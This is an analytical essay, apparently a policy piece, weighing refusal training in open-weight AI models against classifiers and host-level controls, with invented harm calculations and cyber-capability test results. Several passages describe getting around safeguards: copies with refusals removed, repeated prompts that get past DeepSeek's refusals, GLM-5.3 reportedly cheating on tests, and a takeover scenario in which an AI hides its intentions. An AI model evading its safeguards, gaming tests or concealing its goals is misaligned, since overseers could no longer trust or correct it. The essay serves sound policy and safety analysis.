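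Hugging Face published an updated policy in June 2023 (*Announcing our new Community Policy*, 2023). The current rules ban sexual content involving minors and sexual content made without explicit consent. According to *Hugging Face Content Policy* on ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, people must also take steps before uploading to reduce the risk that others will use their content to generate child sexual exploitation or pro-terror material. Hugging Face can remove content and suspend accounts. It can also act case by case on material that breaks no listed rule, though ConductAtlas notes that the clause gives no criteria or procedure for this.

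Read literally, the duty to reduce risk before uploading is hard to reconcile with publishing a copy of a model with its refusals removed, since that makes the model more likely to produce pro-terror material. But Hugging Face hosts thousands of models labelled as having no safeguards, so it evidently doesn't treat removing refusals as a violation in itself.

Hugging Face's policy also bans models intended to damage systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code, and one removal gives a clue to how it applies the ban. In early October 2026 it took down a version of GLM-5.3 that the publisher had advertised for offensive cyber operations, according to 何 (2026), *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現*, a Taiwanese news story relaying an investigation by the publication Transformer. Other models from the same publisher stayed up, including a GLM-5.3 that the publisher claimed refused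 only 7.5% of harmful requests. Another uploader's version of GLM-5.3 also stayed up, although it came with claims that in tests it had successfully produced ransomware and keyloggers, which secretly record what someone types.

If the advertised purpose determined which models were removed, publishers can avoid removal by changing a sentence in the description, much as users can get past some refusals by changing the reason they give. The rule may still do some good, because a casual misuser is more likely to find a model advertised for hacking than one with a technical label, and a publisher who stops advertising that purpose makes the model harder to find.

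Takedowns can also move models to other hosts. Civitai, a site for sharing image models, banned models of real people in 2025 under pressure from payment companies. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reported that Civitai users organised to save the models and uploaded them to Hugging Face. Transformer asked Hugging Face about such models that July for its article *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*. A spokesperson invited people to report violations and didn't answer a question about whether the company looked for them itself.

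In July 2026, after AI Forensics published its audit of Hugging Face's image tools, US Senator Margaret Hassan wrote to the company asking for an explanation (Joint Economic Committee, 2026). According to her letter, Hugging Face had acknowledged a "gap" in safeguards among some makers of image-editing tools, but had reportedly said it wasn't technically possible to filter prompts or scan outputs across the whole platform. Hassan asked whether the company had tried to do so.

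The company has a point about downloaded models, because it can't see what happens on users' machines. Its argument is weaker for Spaces, which people use on its own site. Each Space runs its maker's own code, so a single filter might not fit them all, but Hugging Face could require makers of popular image tools to include one. The eSafety Commissioner's *Hugging Face*, from Australia's online safety regulator, says that a security company already scans models for malicious code, which protects the people who download them. Checking whether a model refuses harmful requests would be harder, because somebody would have to run it.

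### A refusal or a classifier

A developer that doesn't want to train refusals into a model can publish a separate classifier alongside it. OpenAI released one called gpt-oss-safeguard in 2025 with ROOST, a non-profit that builds open safety tools. longform.social's *A new milestone for open source safety infrastructure and transparency* describes it as a model for tackling online harms, including self-harm. In *Toward Community-Governed Safety*, Pistilli and Kaffee welcome the fact that developers can use it to apply their own policies, although OpenAI keeps the policies behind its own safety systems private.

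This is close to what Nina Panickssery wanted in the LessWrong exchange that produced the front-door argument. Her controls included limits on who has full access to a model's inputs. A host can impose such limits, but someone who runs the model at home controls every input. The commenter who disagreed with her accepted that governments could require hosts to add classifiers, but pointed out that users could always run the model themselves.

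The commenter also said that a classifier is far easier to remove than refusals, which understates the difference. The classifier is a separate model, so a home user can avoid it by downloading only the main model, and may never learn that the classifier exists.

Some points also favour Panickssery's side. A security researcher can switch a classifier off without changing the main model, whereas a copy with its refusal training removed may behave differently in ways its user doesn't notice. A school and a hospital can set different rules for their classifiers. If testers find a new problem, the developer can publish a better classifier without retraining the model, though people have to install it.

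How much the default matters depends on where people run the model. Suppose 1,000 casual misusers each make one harmful request, and refusal training and a classifier would each block 80% of the requests. If a quarter of the people refused get the help elsewhere, refusals would stop 600. A classifier at a host would do equally well, because the customer can't switch it off. Among 1,000 people running the model at home, if half never load the classifier and half of those it blocks then turn it off, it would stop only 200.

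| Where the 1,000 misusers run the model | Stopped by refusals | Stopped by a classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 10% at home, every host runs the classifier | 600 | 560 |
| 60% at home, every host runs the classifier | 600 | 360 |
| 10% at home, half of the hosted users on hosts without it | 600 | 290 |

These numbers are invented, but the last row shows that hosts with no added safeguards may matter more than home use. The example also favors the classifier, since it ignores that people blocked by one host could move to another that has no filter. If nearly every host ran a classifier and few people ran models at home, Panickssery would give up very little.

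### How much use passes through hosts

Nobody publishes the split between hosted and home use. Hosts know their own volumes, but no one can count conversations on private computers. The commenter guessed that open-weight models already served more than 50 trillion tokens a day, and argued from this that controls around the model would be hard to enforce. If most of those tokens pass through hosts, the figure is partly evidence against that argument, because hosts can add filters.

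Token counts are also a poor measure of how many people use a model. A business that runs coding agents all day can use as many tokens as thousands of people chatting. If home use were a thousandth of the 50 trillion, it would still be 50 billion tokens a day, enough for 25 million exchanges of 2,000 tokens each. Hosts could therefore handle almost all of the computing while millions of conversations took place on home computers, where nobody could filter them.

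The share also probably varies with the kind of misuse. Hacking benefits from the largest models, which hardly anyone can run at home. Sexual images and threats can be made with much smaller models, and people making them have a reason to keep them private. Average figures for all users would then understate home use among people who misuse models. Hadley writes that use is moving steadily towards local and private computers, for reasons such as cost, privacy and legal compliance, but gives no figures. Surveys of people who use open-weight models would help to estimate the share, as would the misuse reports that Narayanan and Kapoor want hosts to publish.

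### Sharing out the duties

On behalf of Tech Against Terrorism, Hadley wants legal or professional obligations to follow a model along its supply chain, covering compute providers, repositories and hosts. He thinks hosts in particular are well placed to make proportionate checks on customers who run models stripped of refusal training at scale. These checks would not cover someone running such a model on a laptop. A host that serves models from a catalogue knows which model each customer uses, but a company that rents out bare machines would have to ask the customer or inspect the files.

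Narayanan and Kapoor appeal to the legal principle of the least cost avoider, which places responsibility on whoever can prevent a harm at the lowest cost. For hosted use, that is probably the host. When someone runs a model at home, there is no host, and the repository can't monitor the model after it is downloaded. The developer is then the only company that could have acted, by training the model to refuse, filtering its training data or withholding the weights. Their own principle therefore gives developers some reason to keep training refusals.

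Companies that host and store open-weight models have also begun working on the safety of the models themselves. Base Labs, Baseten's research lab, has joined Hugging Face and Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, to develop and publish methods for training, evaluating and monitoring the safety of open-weight models. TecnoAndroid, an Italian technology site, presents the project as a response to the thousands of circulating copies with their safeguards removed and to the weakness of filters added only at the end.

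Base Labs' *Our research agenda* gives a more commercial reason for its safety work. It says many organisations hesitate to use open-weight models because they don't trust them, and promises a "safety stack" to deal with hidden trigger words and censorship, and to bring the models' values closer to those of American developers. These worries are mostly about what a model might do to its own users. Better training could also make refusals more reliable, but the agenda gives no results or timetable. Monitoring may be the most awkward part for Baseten, because its service through Microsoft comes with a promise not to store the conversations that a monitor would need to review.

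## How the value changes as open-weight models become more capable

Nobody can monitor a downloaded model, so the harm a home user can do with a copy whose refusal training has been removed depends largely on how capable the model is. Open-weight models are improving quickly, which raises h, the harm per successful attempt, but probably not equally for every group of misusers.

### The example with a more capable model

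In the invented example used to value refusals, organised groups made ten attempts that each did 1,000 units of harm, and refusals prevented 6,192 of the 28,900 total units. Suppose a new model lets these groups do 100,000 units of harm per attempt. Total harm rises to just over a million units. Refusals still prevent 6,192 units, because they never stopped these groups, but that is now about 0.6% of the total instead of 21%.

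Suppose instead that the model mainly helps people with little skill, and an average casual attempt does 5 units of harm rather than 1. Refusals then prevent 27,792 units, more than four times as much as before.

| What changes | Total harm with no refusals | Harm prevented | Share prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 28,900 | 6,192 | 21% |
| Organised attempts do 100,000 units each | 1,018,900 | 6,192 | 0.6% |
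| Casual attempts do 5 units each | 64,900 | 27,792 | 43% |
| Both | 1,054,900 | 27,792 | 2.6% |
| Both, but the model refuses only 10% of requests behind the extra casual harm | 1,054,900 | 8,892 | 0.8% |

Critics of refusal training can cite the fall in the share from 21% to 0.6%, and defenders can cite the rise in the amount from 6,192 to 27,792 units. The share matters when a developer is deciding whether to publish a model at all, because the developer needs to know how much danger would remain. If the developer is going to publish anyway and is only deciding whether to train refusals into the model, the amount matters, because the cost of the training doesn't grow with the harm that organised groups can do.

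The defenders' figure depends on s, the share of refused people who get the help anyway, staying low for casual misusers. If each casual attempt does 5 units of harm, s could rise from 0.25 to 0.85 before refusals prevented less casual harm than they did originally. Greater capability could raise or lower s. A much better model gives people more reason to make and look for copies with the refusals removed, which would raise s. But older copies of this kind become poorer substitutes, and the largest models are too big to run at home, which would lower it.

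Committed individuals, who made 990 attempts in the example, could matter more than the other two groups. If a capable model let each of their attempts do 1,000 units of harm, as an organised group's does now, refusals would prevent 79,200 units from this group if s, the share of those refused who still get the help, were 90%, but only 7,920 if it were 99%. Nobody has measured s well enough to tell 90% from 99%.

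One person now seems able to do more with the same effort. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) describes a test in which Anthropic gave a small version of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 public information about known flaws in the Chrome browser. The model combined the flaws into a working exploit with eight hours of computing, which cost $20.40, and 20 minutes of human attention. Anthropic's researchers knew how to set up such a task, so a novice might have needed longer or failed.

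### The safety gap grows with size

Dombrowski and colleagues measured the "safety gap", the difference in dangerous capability between a released model and a copy with its refusals removed. They tested five Llama 3 models, with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, and five Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 billion to 72 billion.

A direct test would need real weapons questions with expert answers, which would be dangerous to publish. Dombrowski and colleagues therefore multiplied two safer measures:

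**effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance**

Accuracy is the share of correct answers to multiple-choice questions that are harmless themselves but draw on knowledge relevant to weapons or hacking. Compliance is the share of requests the model answers from a set of 1,111 openly dangerous ones about biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyberattacks.

On the biology questions, accuracy rose from about 55% for the smallest Llama model to about 85% for the largest, with or without refusals. Copies with refusals removed complied with up to 95% of the dangerous requests, compared with under 5% for most released models. The table applies the 5% and 95% rates to both model sizes, so its products illustrate the pattern and are not the scores of particular models.

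| | Llama 3, 1 billion parameters | Llama 3, 405 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on biology questions | 55% | 85% |
| Effective capability as released | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Effective capability when stripped | 0.52 | 0.81 |

The released models look almost equally safe, although the larger one knows far more. Dombrowski and colleagues found that both knowledge and refusals improved with size, so the released models' scores stayed roughly constant while the gap between their knowledge and their scores widened. The gap also widened in Qwen2.5 models.

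Knowledge may have grown more than the accuracy figures suggest, because the smallest model's 55% is not far above the 46% available by always picking the longest answer. But answering harmless exam questions is different from helping someone build a weapon. Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that a model might do worse on dangerous questions, in which case their measure overstates the danger. They tested only two model families, both now old.

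The safety gap, here the difference between 0.04 and 0.81, matters more as models grow, and both critics and defenders of refusal training can cite it. Critics can argue that refusals hide the danger from anyone who tests only the released model, while defenders can argue that refusals withhold help from casual misusers who never look for a copy with the refusals removed.

### How far behind the open models are

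The most capable models have usually been closed. Researchers often estimate how far open-weight models lag behind by finding an earlier closed model that performs about as well as a new open-weight one and counting the months between their releases. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK AI Security Institute estimated that leading open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind on hacking in mid-2026, compared with 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025.

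Other estimates differ. In May 2026, CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind closed models in general ability. A later CAISI assessment matched GLM-5.2, released in June, with a closed model from the previous December. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used an index from the research organisation Epoch AI to compare GLM-5.3, released in August, with closed models.

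| Open-weight model | What the testers compared | Estimated lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | General ability | About 8 months | CAISI |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Short hacking tasks | 5 months | AISI |
| GLM-5.2 | General ability | About 6 months | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2 | Short hacking tasks | 4 months | AISI |
| GLM-5.2 | Attack on a simulated network | Just under 7 months | AISI |
| GLM-5.3 | Index of hacking ability | 6 to 7 months | Barry |

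The lag can depend on the task as much as on the model. AISI's figures suggest the lag has shrunk, but Barry's estimate for a newer model gives no sign that it is still shrinking.

UK AISI and CAISI tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 in July 2026, shortly before the company published the weights (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). One test was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable US models. It finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models finished in six and seven.

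Kimi K3 also attempted to write exploits for 41 known flaws in the part of Chrome that runs web pages' code. It never made the target run code of the attacker's choice, which is the most serious outcome. The most capable US models did so for 20 of the 41 on average. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* cites this result as a sign that alarm about open-weight models may exceed the threat.

GLM-5.3, which Z.ai launched the following month, undercut that reassurance. Kumari reports that it developed complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts on the same benchmark, while Anthropic's closed Claude Mythos Preview did so in 56. Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and has been arguing that such releases are dangerous, ran the test. Its success rates can't be compared with the UK–US figures, because the testers seem to have used different conditions or counting rules, but the two models were close within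 Anthropic's own test.

GLM-5.3 also did well in independent tests. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that it completed 3 of 13 attack scenarios at least once, the best result the security company Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. In separate tests of finding flaws planted in open-source software, code the model had memorised contributed to about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. Some of its apparent skill at finding flaws may therefore be recall, which would help less with software it has never seen.

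A third comparison shows a smaller gap. Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*, a Romanian account of a report in *WIRED*, describes tests that the evaluation company Vals ran on two simulated corporate networks. DeepSeek's model met 73% of the objectives and a restricted OpenAI model met 81%. In the harder scenario, which required moving from one company's network into another's, DeepSeek's model met 21 of 31 objectives and OpenAI's met 27. Each attempt cost $2 to $3 with DeepSeek's model and $17 to $46 with OpenAI's.

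The gap in ability between open-weight and closed models can also exaggerate how far behind a misuser is. The UK–US testers measured the American models' abilities with system-level safeguards off, but the public gets those models with the safeguards on. Someone who downloads Kimi K3 gets all of its ability, so a person whom the closed companies would block may find it more useful than their stronger models.

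Closed models have meanwhile moved further ahead. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took control of a well-defended simulated network in every completed run, although AISI had not deliberately included a way to break in. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. A typical successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168. The test network had no staff watching for intruders and lacked some common protections. A configuration mistake also gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended.

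GPT-6 Astra was released in September 2026. If an open-weight model matched it four to seven months later, anyone could download a model that capable between January and April 2027. This is an extrapolation from AISI's estimate of the lag. AISI warned that the estimate doesn't predict whether open-weight models will reproduce the largest recent jumps in closed models' capabilities.

### Hacking, where refusals do least

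Tests of hacking ability also show how well refusals work, and the results are poor. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits or attack networks. GLM-5.3 refused none of Irregular's tasks. In AISI's tests, DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused, but a few repeated attempts were enough to get past the refusals.

Security teams need the same help, so the developers' choice may be reasonable, but it leaves q, the chance of a refusal, close to zero for this kind of work even before anyone alters the model. As the last row of the first table shows, if the growth in casual harm comes mostly from agents carrying out attacks, and models hardly ever refuse that work, refusals prevent 8,892 units instead of 27,792. Rising capability reliably strengthens the case for refusal training only where developers have trained models to refuse the tasks that are becoming more dangerous.

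The evidence for other subjects is thinner. AISI says that its lag estimates apply only to hacking. A model could be six months behind in hacking and further behind, or not behind at all, in biology.

### Refusal scores as evidence of safety

"Security theater" is a harsh description of refusals that stop some casual misusers. The term fits better when a developer presents a high refusal score as evidence that a model is safe to publish. The score measures how the released model behaves, but the risk from determined actors depends on what the model can do after its refusal training is removed.

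Dombrowski and colleagues found in 2025 that developers of open-weight models generally tested only the version they released. Alibaba reported low rates of compliance with requests about crime, fraud, pornography and privacy for Qwen2.5, but apparently did not test the model after tampering. Meta said it had assessed weapons risks for its Llama models but published neither methods nor results. DeepSeek reported no safety evaluations for R1.

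A refusal score is still useful if the tester explains what it covers. CAISI noted that its results for GLM-5.2 measured resistance to prompts meant to trick the model, and that people who run an open-weight model themselves can get around its safeguards whatever its score.

The cost of treating the score as proof of safety rises with capability, and the example shows how quickly. Let T be the total harm without refusals, B the harm that refusals prevent, and p the chance that the developer publishes the model only because its refusals look reassuring. If it would have published anyway, refusals prevent B. If the refusals tipped the decision, they are responsible for the harm that remains, T − B. The expected benefit is:

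**(1 − p) × B − p × (T − B) = B − p × T**

Refusal training therefore does good on balance only if p is less than B / T, the share of harm it prevents. In the original example, the chance that the training tips the decision must be below 21%. When organised groups can do 100,000 units of harm per attempt, that limit falls to 0.6%. The calculation leaves out the benefits of publishing the model and assumes that none of the harm would happen without it, so the real limits should be higher. Still, a small chance of false confidence that hardly matters for a weak model can outweigh all the benefits of refusals on a very capable one.

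### Testing the model with its refusals removed

A developer can avoid this by testing what a determined actor with access to the weights could make the model do. The UK AI Security Institute calls this kind of worst-case evaluation, run after hostile further training, a crucial step before an open-weight release.

According to Transformer, before publishing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI delayed the release for more safety testing, trained the model to carry out malicious tasks under controlled conditions, and measured how dangerous it became. It concluded that the altered model was not substantially more dangerous than other existing models, open or closed, and went ahead with the release. DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability within weeks without presenting comparable testing.

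The gpt-oss release came with a published test of what the altered model can do, although some people who want routine testing have said that no major open-weight release has included a published test. Their claim may still be correct if they mean that no developer has published a test of how hard its refusals are to remove. That kind of test matters less for a release decision, because a developer that assumes someone will remove the refusals mainly needs to know what the altered model could do.

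Transformer's contributors object that OpenAI tested the model under its own framework, without external oversight, and against a baseline that keeps changing, which lets small increases in danger add up across releases.

Outsiders can run these tests once the weights are public, as Anthropic did with GLM-5.3. Kumari reports that Anthropic's researchers weakened the refusals in a copy of the model, which could still do most of its normal work. Defenders can learn what to expect from such tests, but too late to affect the release. A worst-case test can also underestimate the danger, because later users may have better tools or more money. AISI thinks its own tests slightly understate what open-weight models can do, since it made no special effort to get the best performance out of them.

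### What developers and governments could do

If a worst-case test shows that a model is dangerous, the simplest response is to keep the weights private, which the UK AI Security Institute lists as a strong defence. According to an Astral Codex Ten essay, few organisations publicly call for a general ban on open weights, though Anthropic has said it supports open-weight models that lack dangerous capabilities. The essay also notes that the industry expects open-weight models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year, so Anthropic's condition could soon exclude the best ones. Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, warned in August 2026 that open-weight models with near-leading hacking skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". OpenAI had signed the industry letter in favour of open weights the month before.

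Withholding one model achieves little if a competitor publishes a similar one. It also takes a useful tool from defenders, such as the Hugging Face team that used GLM-5.2 to analyse an attack after hosted models had refused to help. This argument against withholding is strongest for a model that only matches what is already public. It doesn't apply to a model that is clearly ahead of every other open-weight model, because for some months nobody else could supply the same help.

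Moonshot AI has instead tried to make the model itself less dangerous. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that the company removed hacking-related material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights it planned to publish by 4 November. The model scored 81.0% on the company's own hacking benchmark, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without the cuts, but it still outperformed its predecessor. Nobody outside the company has verified the figures.

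Moonshot says it aims not to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". How much this limits the company depends on whether the frontier includes closed models. If it does, Moonshot could meet this aim and still release an open-weight model that matches the best closed ones, giving everyone abilities that OpenAI and Anthropic reserve for vetted customers.

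In a staged release, a developer gives access to a few people, then to more, and watches what happens before deciding whether to publish the weights. Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks and gave selected security partners access in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Partners can find and fix flaws in that time, but two weeks is short for organisations that take months to install updates. Monitoring the early stages can also miss determined actors, who can wait for the download. Staging is most useful when the developer has decided beforehand which findings would make it stop.

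AISI treats the lag between closed and open-weight models as time to prepare. Defenders who can use the best closed models have several months to find and repair weaknesses before open-weight models catch up. Some evidence suggests that early access helps. Mediafax reproduces a social media post summarising a study of 13 large US firms to which Anthropic gave early access to Claude Mythos Preview. These firms disclosed about 120% more software flaws than a comparison group of Chinese technology firms, or about 36 more per firm each month. Compared with 26 large firms from outside China, the gain was only about 40%. Anthropic chose the 13 firms, which may have been better prepared anyway, and the study counted disclosed flaws, not repaired ones.

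Those firms also have large security teams, and a small hospital or local council probably can't use the time as well. The plan suits hacking better than other misuse because a software flaw can be fixed once for everybody, while no similar fix protects people from a pathogen or a fake nude image. The plan also assumes that the companies with closed models stay ahead and share access widely enough for others besides their chosen partners to prepare.

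Scott Alexander would instead wait for a first serious incident. He thinks open weights probably won't be sustainable in the long run, but that governments resist preparing for a threat and react strongly once it has done damage. He therefore thinks campaigners should use their political influence to push for early action only where the first warning would come too late. He puts an AI takeover in that category, because a clever system would hide its intentions until it was ready. He excludes criminal hacking, because a few very expensive attacks would provoke a ban long before society collapsed. He applies the same reasoning to bioterrorism. He expects AI to make attacks twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective, and thinks a small attack that killed two people would be enough to make governments act.

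Alexander himself raises the strongest objection, which is that bioterrorism is so rare, and AI is improving so fast, that there might be no attack between those two levels of capability. If attacks happen at random at an average rate of λ a year, the chance of seeing none in t years is e^(−λt). With invented figures of one attack every two years and a one-year gap between the levels, the chance of no warning is about 61%. Alexander replies that AI would probably make attacks more frequent as well as more deadly. If the rate rose to, say, three a year, the chance of no warning would fall to about 5%. For an attack to serve as a warning, governments would also have to recognise that AI had helped.

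Refusal training could make an early warning from small attacks less likely, because refusals are most likely to stop the incompetent attackers who would carry out those attacks, while leaving the worst attackers unhindered. A period without attacks is therefore weak evidence that open-weight models are safe.

A more basic problem with waiting is that a ban can't recall weights people have already downloaded. The damage those copies could still do would depend on how capable open-weight models had become before anyone acted. Supporters of openness also have a reason not to wait, since Transformer's contributors fear that a single major misuse could turn the public against open weights altogether.
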